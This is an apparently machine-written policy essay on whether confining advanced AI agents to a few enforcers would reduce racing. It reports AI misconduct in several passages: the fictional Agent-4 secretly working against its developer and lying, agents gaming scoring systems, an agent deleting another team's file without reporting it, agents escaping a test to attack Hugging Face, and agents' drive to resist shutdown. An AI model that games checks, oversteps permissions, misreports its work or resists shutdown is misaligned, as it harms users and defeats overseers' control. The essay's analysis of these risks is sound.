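# Whether restricting AI agents to a few trusted enforcers reduces racing and permits cautious development

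## What a closed enforcer tier would be and why it is proposed

A closed enforcer tier is an arrangement, so far hypothetical, for governing very capable AI. Only a few states, companies or joint projects may build and run advanced AI agents, and they also enforce the ban on everyone else. The main argument for it is safety. Its defenders expect a small group of developers to race each other less than a large one would, work more slowly, and spend the extra time making their systems safe. Whether they are right is a separate question from whether such a tier would be fair, but the two are connected, because a tier that most of the world resents may not be able to exclude others for long.

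### Agents and services

An AI service performs a bounded task on request and has no continuing goals of its own. The usual example is machine translation, where the task ends once the text is translated. An AI agent pursues goals over many steps with little human direction. For example, an owner might tell a system to make as much money as it can and then leave it running. The system might open accounts, write software and hire people. It would also have some reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, because it can't earn money while it is off.

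AI agents and AI services differ in what they seek, not in how intelligent they are. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report by the engineer Eric Drexler for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the example of a translation system that could know a great deal of psychology, history and geophysics and translate better for it. If its developers optimise it for quality and low cost, any computation it spends on something other than translation is waste, so harder optimisation narrows what the system does. Drexler's slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), say that by default an agent seeks resources and autonomy and becomes more powerful and general under stronger optimisation, while a service seeks to complete its task and becomes more effective and focused.

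Drexler saw no bright line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he counted stable, task-focused agents among the things a service economy would supply. A coding system that works alone for a day and then stops falls somewhere in the middle. This is awkward for a regime that allows services to everyone and agents to almost no one, because its rules have to define what counts as a permitted service.

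### Drexler's alternative to a single general agent

In Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model, many bounded services can together do any task and improve themselves. Much early writing on AI risk assumed instead that progress would end in one general agent with these abilities. Drexler argued that AI research is a set of tasks, such as designing algorithms, running tests and fixing what fails. As AI improves, developers can automate more of these tasks, which speeds up further improvement. One of the tasks is building a new service when a customer wants one. A collection of services that can build any service it lacks is general as a whole, even if no single service is.

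In this picture, AI systems improve through a development process that people can inspect, rather than by rewriting themselves, and people can have rival systems check each other's work. In cancer research, for example, people would use separate services to analyse data, compare research proposals and predict how a plan would affect patients, rather than giving an agent the goal of curing cancer. People would still make the decisions about money, experiments and clinical use. Drexler concluded that self-modifying general agents offered "no compelling value", since services could do the same work at less risk.

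That conclusion depends on services keeping up with agents. Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, doubted that they would. He argued that it is hard to make powerful services safe one by one, and hard to combine weak ones into something that competes with a unified agent (Ngo 2019). If he was right, somebody would always have a commercial or military reason to build the agent.

Later events supported the doubters on this point, and Drexler partly conceded it. In his 2023 update, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he wrote that he had expected specialised systems for specialised jobs, but a single large language model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He thought this weakened, though not decisively, his argument that general agents are harder to build than services. He still knew of no persuasive case that powerful unitary agents were worth more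 than equally capable combinations of task-focused agents. But he now judged general agents to be more accessible than he had thought, and likely to be developed.

### Why a world of services might need enforcers

Even if services do keep up, anyone who has enough of them can make an agent. For example, an operator could connect a service that writes plans and another that carries out the next step of a plan, give both access to the internet, and run them in a loop. Each part is bounded, but the loop will run for as long as the operator likes. The service model still has a real advantage over a unified agent, because the plan is a readable document that a person or another service can check before anything happens. But an operator in a hurry can remove that check.

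Drexler listed the possibility that services could build agents among the risks of his own model. He expected general agents to arrive "unless actively prevented", which raises the question of who would prevent them.

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) distinguishes local solutions, which make one AI system safe, from global solutions, which ensure that no AI system anywhere is dangerous. A developer's decision to build only services is local, since it protects nobody from developers who decide otherwise. It can become global through an international agreement, or if the first developer to adopt it grows powerful enough to impose it on the rest. Turchin and colleagues thought that only a powerful global government could make a legal ban on self-improving agents work. A United Nations agency modelled on the International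 Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, would need faster and tighter controls than the IAEA has, as well as the authority to use force. They regarded such an agency as effectively a world government and expected little support for one unless a spectacular accident came first.

Drexler's own proposal was to use AI services for defence. AI systems would first compete in simulation, some designing attacks and others defences, under conditions that favour the attackers. Defenders would then deploy the defences that survived, with far more resources than any attacker could gather. Surveillance would cap the physical capabilities of any untrusted party, and security measures would block the remaining threats. He argued that even a very intelligent and hostile agent could not seize power in a world prepared this way, and he did not aim to abolish agents.

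One of the plan's two weak points is timing. It requires a period in which the defenders have extremely strong services and nobody yet has an agent of similar strength. Drexler gave reasons to think that services could come first, but even if they do, the gap could be short. If services could be assembled into an agent in a few weeks, the defenders would have only that long.

The other question is whether services are enough for the job. Watching for rule-breakers looks like a bounded task in which a system reads data-centre records and flags unusual ones. Dealing with an agent that has evaded monitoring is less clearly bounded. The agent may copy itself and change tactics at machine speed, and whatever pursues it has to keep pursuing a goal across many steps, which is roughly what "agent" means. Drexler granted that tactical situations may call for superhumanly fast responses, but held that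 people could still make the strategic choices, picking at their own pace from options that AI systems prepare.

The case for a closed tier depends on whether even police work can be broken down into bounded tasks. If it can, the enforcers don't need agents, and the case for giving them a monopoly on agents is much weaker. The argument for the tier assumes that it can't, so the enforcers need the agents they deny to others, and the world divides into those who may have agents and those who may not. This assumption is plausible but untested, because nobody has pitted a guard made of services against a hostile agent at anything like the scale in question.

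### Three defining features

An arrangement is an enforcer tier only if it has few members, excludes everyone else from advanced AI agents, and gives its members a duty to enforce that exclusion. A market with few leading companies but no exclusion is only concentrated, since newcomers may enter if they can afford to. If a regulator licenses a handful of developers and does the policing itself, the licensees are a privileged group but not an enforcer tier. A ban that also binds the enforcers doesn't create a tier either, because it gives them no access that others lack.

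Outsiders would keep their AI services, so a hospital in an excluded country could still use AI to read scans, and a company there could still use it to translate contracts. But people can also make agents from such services, so the members would have to restrict something that agents require, perhaps the strongest services or the hardware. Turchin and colleagues listed candidates for such control, including supercomputers, electricity and chip factories. They counted around 200 chip factories worldwide in 2019.

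The number of members affects how the tier would work. With a sole developer, it resembles what Turchin and colleagues call a "One AI" solution, in which the owner of the first very powerful system prevents all others. With several members, it is closer to their scenario of many AI systems that police one another. Drexler left the choice open. He wrote that centralised capabilities would make central control easier, while dividing complementary capabilities among organisations could make each depend on the others and open itself to their scrutiny. A tier with several members might divide capabilities this way to keep its members honest. Some check would be needed, because the means of stopping a foreign laboratory from building an agent are also the means of dominating the country it stands in. Turchin and colleagues saw a related danger in any plan to use the first advanced AI as an instrument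 of world power, because it gives people a motive to militarise AI.

### The safety claim as a chain

None of this yet shows that a tier would make AI safer. The claim that it would do so by permitting slower and more careful work has five links:

1. Exclusion holds. Outsiders do not build advanced agents in secret, steal them, or catch up by some route that the members failed to close.
2. With fewer developers, each member feels less pressure from rivals.
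3. Under less pressure, members develop new capabilities more slowly.
4. Members put the time they gain into safety work, and not into products, weapons or a larger lead.
5. That work lowers the risk of catastrophe.

The chain fails if any link fails. Two members who fear only each other may race as hard as ten would. A sole developer with no rival in sight may slow down but spend the extra years on something other than alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Or its researchers may work seriously on alignment and not find what they need. Fairly good odds at each link can still leave poor odds for the whole chain. For illustration, if each of the five links had a four-in-five chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, all five would hold with probability 0.8⁵, or about one in three. In practice, each link will hold to some degree, and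 a tier that slowed its members slightly could still improve safety somewhat.

A tier might also reduce risk even if its members work at full speed. If agents are dangerous, having fewer places that build them means fewer places where something can go wrong. The benefit depends on outsiders staying excluded and on members being no more reckless than the developers they displace. This claim is more modest than the five-link one, and evidence for it should not count as evidence that members would use their position to be cautious.

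### Where evidence can come from

No government has adopted an enforcer tier, so there is none to observe. The closest large arrangement is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises five states as nuclear powers. Its other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and international inspectors check on them. The treaty limits nuclear status to a small group, but it does not give that group a special duty to enforce the limit. What enforcement there is has come through measures such as the sanctions on Iran and North Korea. Other weapons programmes and concentrated industries show how organisations with few rivals behave, though in most such industries high costs keep newcomers out, rather than enforcement by incumbents. Proposals for a single national AI project are closer in subject, but they are still plans, so they offer no results to study. Formal models and laboratory experiments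 can isolate one link, such as how the number of competitors affects the care each one takes, but they rely on assumptions that real developers may not meet.

As of December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the strongest AI agents available to the public, and the leading companies have stronger models they have not released. Chinese developers make the best models that anyone can download and run on their own machines, which are some months behind. Anyone setting up a closed tier now would have to decide what to do about the copies of downloadable models already in circulation.

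## The case that fewer developers would be more careful

Defenders of a closed tier start from how AI companies behave now. They argue that close rivals make developers less careful, that a crowded field is likely to include someone who acts rashly, and that a developer far enough ahead can stop to fix problems. A tier could meet the conditions of one of these arguments without meeting the others. For example, a tier of two evenly matched developers would be small, but neither would have a lead that allowed it to stop.

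### What rivalry costs now

A company that tests a model for an extra month bears the cost of the delay, while most of the people who benefit from a safer model pay nothing for it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a research review that over 100 experts contributed to, treats this as a market failure. A company that delays a release also risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. Governments face a similar trade-off if they think other countries are not taking comparable measures. Bengio and colleagues describe this incentive but don't measure its effect. They write that firms that invest heavily in safety "may" fall behind, and they found little evidence on whether leading developers' voluntary measures work in the long run.

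In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to assess its new model o3, after allowing six months for GPT-4. The newspaper relied on eight people familiar with the matter (*OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing*, 2025). According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, people involved described less thorough testing and too few resources, and sources said that OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. The complaints about quality matter because a shorter test isn't always a worse one. A developer that has already written its tests can run them faster. The evidence about motive is weaker, since OpenAI might have hurried to please customers or investors even if no rival had been close.

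Anthropic's safety policy is a better documented case, because the company published its reasons. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The policy later included an exception that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. It now keeps one list of safeguards that it plans to adopt whatever others do, and a more demanding list that it recommends to the whole industry but won't commit to alone.

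Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, explains the company's decision to loosen its policy as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that its competitors are doing the same. It loosened the policy because it expected a rival to force it to, though it wrote that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

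When it announced the change, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition: it often couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements by itself. A company without rivals would have had the same trouble with the thresholds. The strictest requirements might be easier for a government-backed tier to meet, since they include protecting models from the most capable state hackers, which would probably take help from national security agencies. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reported that Anthropic did cite "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, judged in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies the story but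 doesn't seem wrong.

The same history also provides some evidence against the tier, because rivals sometimes copy each other's precautions as well as their speed. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and Anthropic acted alone in introducing its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, at what it called reasonable cost. A defender of the tier can answer that this works for safeguards that are cheap relative to revenue, but that a pause of several months would be expensive.

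People inside the companies seem to agree. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing AI development, should that become necessary. Experts said the signatories appealed to government because no single company can credibly slow down alone, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). The signatories did not ask for limits on who may develop AI, and a common rule for all developers would meet their request at least as well as an enforcer tier. Still, their statement supports a premise the tier's defenders need, that developers with close rivals find it hard to slow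 down even when their own senior staff want the option. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), however, reviews laboratory and other behavioural studies of competition and reports that pressure can encourage riskier choices, but that the effect depends on the setting.

### More actors, more chances of a mistake

Even if every developer cared only about the common good and not about winning, a larger field could be more dangerous. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several actors who can each do something that affects everybody. With AI, this might be releasing a new and very capable agent. Each actor judges separately whether the action would do more good than harm. Even if most of them correctly judge that it would do more harm, one who misjudges it can still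 go ahead. In effect, the most optimistic actor decides for everyone, and the more actors there are, the more likely it is that one will be optimistic enough to act.

In their model, each actor's estimate of the action's value is the true value plus a random error, and an actor goes ahead if the estimate is above zero. Say the true value is negative, and let p be the chance that one actor's error is large enough to make it look positive. The probability that this actor holds back is then 1 − p. If errors are independent, the probability that all n actors hold back is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, or (1 − p)ⁿ. The probability that at least one goes ahead is therefore

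1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Nobody knows p, the chance that a single developer makes the mistake, for decisions about advanced AI. If it were 5%, a figure used only for illustration, the chance that at least one developer makes the mistake would be about 14% with three developers (1 − 0.95³) and about 64% with twenty (1 − 0.95²⁰). Bostrom and colleagues give an example with less reliable actors, in which the action's true value is one standard deviation of the actors' estimation error below zero. In that example, the chance of a mistake reaches about half with only four actors.

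These figures depend heavily on the assumption that AI developers err independently, which they surely don't. The companies hire from the same pool of people, read the same papers and run similar tests, so one misleading result could fool all of them. If every developer erred on exactly the same occasions, the chance of a mistake would be 5% whether there were three of them or twenty. In a less extreme hypothetical case, the danger is obvious in nine situations out of ten and nobody misjudges it, but in the tenth the evidence is misleading and each developer independently has an even chance of going ahead. Each developer still errs 5% of the time overall, but the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 9% with three developers and 10% with twenty, so limiting the field to three would achieve very little.

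The formula also uses the same p for every actor. If one reckless company accounts for most of the risk, keeping it out matters more than the total number of actors, and admitting it to the tier would undo most of the gain. Risk also accumulates over repeated decisions. If three members each face ten such decisions, with the same independent 5% chance of error each time, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. A small tier would therefore mostly postpone a mistake unless each member were also more careful.

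How the actors decide can matter more than how many they are. The curse arises because any one of them can go ahead alone. If three members again had independent errors at 5%, but acted only when at least two of them agreed, they would make the mistake in 0.7% of cases, compared with 5% for a sole developer. Bostrom and colleagues recommend remedies of this kind, such as pooling information, voting, or deferring to an institution. They note that a group could also avoid the curse by letting one arbitrary member decide for everyone, but this would expose the group to that member's errors and biases. A tier with a sole developer would be exposed to that developer's errors and biases in the same way.

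Some remedies don't exclude anyone. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to hold off on recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until a conference at Asilomar the following year had set safety guidelines. Actors who can't coordinate can still allow for the chance that they are wrong. In one of Bostrom and colleagues' examples, an actor who knows that one other could act should go ahead only if it estimates the benefit at more than 0.54 standard deviations of the estimation error. With four actors in all, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a reply posted on the forum LessWrong, likewise argues that the curse is not a flaw of collective action as such. Supporters of a tier therefore also have to argue that twenty developers won't adopt such habits, or that nobody could check whether they had.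 This is plausible for companies that compete and don't share test results.

A version of the curse also applies to pauses. Bostrom and colleagues extend the model to cases where any one actor can spoil something that needs everyone's participation. A worthwhile pause is such a case if it collapses as soon as one developer refuses to join. If each developer had a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, the pause would fail 14% of the time with three developers and 64% of the time with twenty. The tier's defenders may do better to use the formula this way, since it explains why a small group could more easily agree to stop.

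Bostrom and colleagues concede that much historical progress came from people who acted against the views of their contemporaries. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access to them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* treats this concession as a reason to reject their advice. But people could undo many of the mavericks' failures, and unilateral action is more dangerous when nobody can reverse its effects, as would probably be the case if a developer lost control of a powerful agent.

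### Spending a lead on safety

A developer's lead is how long it could stop before its nearest rival caught up. A developer that finds a warning sign while ahead can stop making its systems more capable, investigate, repair what it can, and start again before the rival passes it. If the rival keeps a steady pace, a developer with a six-month lead can stop for six months, or work at half speed for a year, losing half a month of its lead every month. In general, a lead of L months lasts L ÷ (1 − s) months, where s is the developer's speed as a fraction of its rival's. A developer with a two-week lead has almost no time for any of this, even if its staff are worried.

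A closed tier could enlarge the lead in two ways. It could slow the nearest rival by holding outsiders back, or it could pool several projects' computing power so that the leader moves faster once it resumes. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, illustrates the second. In the story, the leading company, OpenBrain, is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, and has an AI system called Agent-4 that secretly works against the company. In October 2027 researchers present circumstantial evidence that Agent-4 can't be trusted, and the scenario then splits into two endings.

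In the slowdown ending, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain cuts the link that lets copies of Agent-4 coordinate and brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which quintuples its expertise. The researchers question isolated copies and catch them telling contradictory lies. OpenBrain then shuts Agent-4 down, returns to an older system, and trains a replacement called Safer-1, which reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 still has the wrong goals, but it can't plot without somebody noticing. It is also much weaker, speeding up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4.

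This uses up OpenBrain's lead, and by December DeepCent has a system of similar ability. But in November the US president had used the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, to effectively shut down the AI projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain. Those companies have to sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world's AI-relevant computing from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's. In January OpenBrain builds a system that is both readable and properly aligned, and by February it is ahead again, with research running at 200 times the normal speed against DeepCent's 150.

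In the story, then, consolidation sustains the slowdown but comes after the decision to slow down. That decision comes from public anger, a leaked memo and the committee members' own fear of the system, and one switched vote would have tied it. In the other ending, OpenBrain has the same evidence and the same two-month lead but keeps racing. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the racing ending first because it seemed most plausible to them. They wrote the slowdown ending by asking what would most likely leave people in control. Since they chose the outcome before the path to it, the success of alignment in the story is no evidence that it would succeed in reality.

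They also warn that the slowdown ending is not a recommendation, although they think slowing was the better choice. Even in the story, the consolidation has bad consequences. Some of the people running the merged project fantasise about taking over the world, and once the United States regains its lead, the president decides to use it to defeat China instead of making a deal. The team makes its recommendation in a later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which, according to Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China agree on a verified slowdown.

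### Designs for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse examined what the United States government should do if it took direct control of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every kind of thinking. The paper proposes ways to make such a project less dangerous, based partly on interviews with experts. It takes no position on whether the project is a good idea.

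Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run immediately if they suspected an extreme and imminent risk. They would go through one designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model so that the model couldn't persuade them not to stop. A longer halt would need approval from increasingly senior people, and the project's board would have the final say. The project would also have to stop at fixed checkpoints, such as before training a large model, using it internally or giving it access to more systems. At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. The project could continue only if a supermajority of the board agreed.

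The board would consist mainly of civilian experts, and Congress would give it legal power to refuse. A separate team would estimate the risk of catastrophe at each checkpoint but have no part in managing it. Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a hard limit on how much AI systems may speed up the project's research, since research that goes 30 times faster could need 30 times as many hours of human review. A separate unit would track foreign progress, because the people building AGI would have a motive to exaggerate it. Several Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made the atomic bomb programme less cautious than it should have been.

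*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes a more ambitious design, in which the consortium would be the world's only advanced AI developer. The enforcers would be the states that signed its founding treaty. They would ban everyone else from using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train a model, make cloud-computing companies enforce the limit, and control the supply of specialised chips. Narrow systems, for uses such as medical imaging, would remain legal.

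MAGIC would begin with models no more capable than existing ones, and try to build equally capable systems that people can understand and whose limits they can prove. If it succeeded, it would slowly move on to more capable systems. If it couldn't prove a system safe, it would stop and wait for new evidence. *Taking control* (2023), a related set of policy proposals, says the global limit on computing would let MAGIC do this research without a race. Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that many research groups with different approaches would probably make faster progress on safety than one. As a compromise, they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, which would be harder to secure than a single one.

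A feature would produce caution, rather than depend on leaders already being cautious, if it slowed down even leaders who want to go fast. The safety-case rule would do this if the board is independent. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that nobody may be able to write a watertight case for a very advanced model before the time comes to train it, so pauses are likely to be necessary. The limit on AI-driven research would also slow these leaders down if somebody outside the research team enforced it. The right of junior staff to halt a run would slow them down for a few hours, after which their superiors would decide whether to resume it.

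MAGIC's mandate to build systems as safely as possible, rather than as soon as possible, fails this test because it describes what its leaders should want. Its rule against continuing without proof would pass if an outside body judged the proof. Hausenloy and colleagues mention a monitoring agency but don't describe it as having the power to refuse the next model. They also leave aside whether a global ban is politically feasible and what rules would enforce it, so they are assuming that MAGIC would have no rivals.

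Most of the features that would produce caution don't require limiting the number of developers. A government could demand safety cases from twenty companies and give a board power over all of them. A single project has the added advantage, according to Hastings-Woodhouse, that it can set one group of thresholds for pausing without the risk that competition between companies will weaken them. That advantage covers only the companies inside the project. Hastings-Woodhouse expects that when tests are inconclusive, fear of being overtaken by a foreign adversary could still tempt the people running the project to accept some risk of catastrophe.

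## The case that closing the field would not end the race

In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar ask what would change if the United States had one AGI project instead of several. This "centralising" could mean merging the existing projects or shutting down all but the leader. It would restrict development less than an enforcer tier would, because nobody would stop China from building agents, but it bears on the claim that developers feel less pressure when there are fewer of them. The paper is a "rough research note" without data or a formal model, so Davidson and Hadshar can give the direction of each effect but not its size.

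### Rivalry inside the country

Critics of closing the field accept that a single project would reduce racing among American companies, but they doubt it would do so by much, partly because teams inside a project can race each other. For example, two groups with different designs for the next model might compete for the same computing power, and a group that spent an extra month on tests could lose its share. A merger would still help somewhat, since the project's leaders could see both groups' results and reward the careful one.

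Davidson and Hadshar's other reason is that a merger looks best when the alternative is an unregulated race. They compare it instead with several companies under government rules, such as a requirement that a central body approve the training of any significantly more capable model. If such rules work, the country gets most of the benefit without the merger. One commenter objected that rules this intrusive are already centralisation, because one body decides who may train what. One of the authors replied that "centralisation" should mean a single project with sole control of the technology, which is what worries them. The disagreement is partly about the word, since both sides accept that a central decision could slow several rivals down, but they also differ on whether one organisation must own the systems.

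The US government has since slowed rivals without merging them. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #77*, report that OpenAI first previewed GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to two models because of their cyber capabilities. These requests held back releases, but a company can keep building its next model while the last one waits for approval. Davidson and Hadshar admit that good regulation is hard in such a young field, and they list the possibility that regulation fails among the main ways they could be wrong.

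### The lead over China

A larger American lead would give the United States less reason to race China, so going faster now could let it go more slowly later. Nobody knows the real figures, but suppose, with invented ones, that pooling the companies' computing power raised the American lead from six months to nine. The merged project could then work at half speed for 18 months before China caught up, instead of 12. But if China responded with its own merger and cut the lead to five months, the project could work at half speed for only ten.

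The lead could also shrink in other ways. A merged project would probably be more bureaucratic and might produce fewer new ideas. China might try to slow the project, for example by blockading Taiwan, or try harder to steal its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

Some commenters thought a single project would be easier to protect. One imagined a thief with a 50% chance of success against a merged project, or a 33% chance against each of three separate companies, which gives about a 70% chance (1 − 0.67³) of robbing at least one of the three. One author replied that what matters is whether each project is secure enough, and expected that the government could protect two to five projects to a high standard.

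Another commenter questioned why a merger would provoke China, arguing that a model with a given level of capability is equally worth stealing whoever built it. An author replied that if the United States decided to pool the whole country's resources, China would conclude from the decision itself that AGI matters more than anything else and that the United States is out to dominate. This seems plausible, but it's a guess about how China's government would interpret the merger.

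A lead also helps only if those who hold it are willing to use it to slow down. A government that had justified its project as a way to beat China might find it politically harder to pause, even with a bigger lead than separate companies would have had, because an official who proposed stopping would be arguing against the project's purpose. One commenter pointed out that a government could centralise for safety instead. An author agreed that this would make a difference but thought it much less likely, because there was already so much talk of beating China.

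Other commenters thought a single project would be easier to stop because fewer people would have to agree, and an author also accepted this. One decision could halt all American work, but people who took charge in order to win might never make it.

Commenters also disagreed about whether a merged project would be slow, which a defender of the tier might welcome. One cited nuclear fusion, saying that researchers on many projects were learning quickly in the 1960s, but that progress became very slow after funders concentrated on one type of large reactor. Another replied that the necessary magnets and materials probably didn't exist yet, so the concentration may have been a result of the difficulty rather than its cause. One of the authors did not favour slowness caused by bureaucracy, because bureaucracy also makes a project less competent, and reducing the risks would take competent work.

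Because a country can regulate all of its own companies but not those abroad, one author thought the case for merging the American and Chinese projects was probably stronger than the case for merging American projects with each other, but that the two countries were very unlikely to agree to it. If both countries joined a tier as separate members, they would still be rivals.

### A verdict about power

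Davidson and Hadshar think it's very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power. A sole project would have no competitor with the expertise and motive to expose wrongdoing, and no commercial need to sell its best systems to anyone else. It would also be closer to the government. Its leaders could give its AI systems hidden loyalties to a small group, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to find them. The project's founders could write in checks and balances, but later leaders could drop them more easily because the project wouldn't need them to survive competition.

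None of this means that a single project would race as hard as several companies. Their claim about racing is weaker. They say in their analysis that the effect on racing with China is unclear, but in defending their best guess they say that such racing would probably intensify.

The conclusion also depends on how they rank the dangers. Both put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, lower than many people in the field do. Someone who thinks losing control of AI is much more likely than a coup could accept their worries about power and still want the merger. They reply that even then the answer is unclear, because a fiercer race with China could make loss of control more likely. But China's response is one of the things they are least sure about, and for such a reader the case against merging depends heavily on it.

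### The race to the top

Competition can also raise safety standards, which people in the field call a race to the top. Davidson and Hadshar suggest that companies might examine their competitors' systems for faults, publish safety research to look more responsible, and build safer products to the extent that customers want them and can tell the difference. A merger would remove these incentives along with the pressure to hurry.

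One commenter saw no sign of such a race in 2024. The companies had published safety research, but little of it was directly useful in products, and sharing a real solution to alignment would give competitors valuable secrets. The commenter also doubted that customers would care, since they rarely switch companies for ethical reasons. An author answered that safe AI is different from ethical investing, because customers benefit from an AI that won't act against them. But a system with the wrong goals might behave well in everyday use, in which case customers wouldn't notice the problem.

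The two returned to the subject after OpenAI released o3 in 2025. The commenter said several companies had released models that blatantly lied, and many customers, the commenter included, had switched to them because they were more capable. The author agreed that this weakened the case for a race to the top, but doubted that a government-led project would do much better by default. The author had also become more worried about racing, and now thought two projects were probably better than either one or six. This is a concession to defenders of a small field, but it doesn't extend to a ban on outsiders.

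Evidence from 2026 is also mixed. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some outside testers said they were getting far less time to study models before release. But Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, argues that China's AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as secondary. *anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary from September 2026, says that OpenAI and Anthropic fought to establish a taboo against training methods that make a model's written reasoning harder to monitor. Both companies had also paused parts of their work that they couldn't trust. But the commentary describes a newer technique as a threat to the taboo and suggests that laws might be needed to prevent a race to the bottom.

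### How often rival companies' agents cheat

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. Gray Swan's co-founder Zico Kolter hopes it will inspire a race to the top, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it. Gray Swan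 tested 20 models, including these:

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

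These figures suggest that competition neither lowers every company to the same poor standard nor raises every company's standards. OpenAI has close rivals, yet its agent cheated least, while two other companies released agents that cheated in more than half of their runs.

These figures can't show the effect of competition, since there is no sole developer to compare these companies with. Google's models alone range from 8.0% to 62.8%, which covers most of the overall range, and rivalry between companies doesn't obviously explain a gap between two products of the same company. Greater capability may not explain it either, since *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the AI risk research institute MIRI, finds mixed results on whether more capable models cheat more often.

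Training methods are a more likely explanation. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a study of cheating by five OpenAI and Anthropic models in cybersecurity tests. The reported rates ran from 7.8% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to 茄子 (2026), in *最新安全评估报告*, a Chinese news report on the study. The true rates may be higher, because the study used an automated monitor that could miss some cases. The institute's researchers concluded that cheating depends largely on how a developer trains its models. If so, developers can reduce cheating when they have a reason to, and competition for customers could give them one.

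If developers are racing to the top, their agents should improve over time. The cheating rate of Anthropic's agents fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5, although the estimates are rough (the range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%). Anthropic might have wanted to keep up with OpenAI, but it would want to fix cheating even without rivals, because an agent that cheats does bad work. OpenAI had its own reason to act after its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test in July and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for ways to fool the scoring system. A sole developer would also find such an incident embarrassing, but it wouldn't lose customers to a competitor.

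Gray Swan's tracker is too new to have influenced any of these scores. If the developers at the bottom of the table improved sharply now that customers can see the results, that would be better evidence for a race to the top. Customers would still have to decide which kind of safety they care about. Google's newest models were among the best when Gray Swan tested whether attackers could hijack agents with instructions hidden in material the agents read.

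### More projects, more attempts

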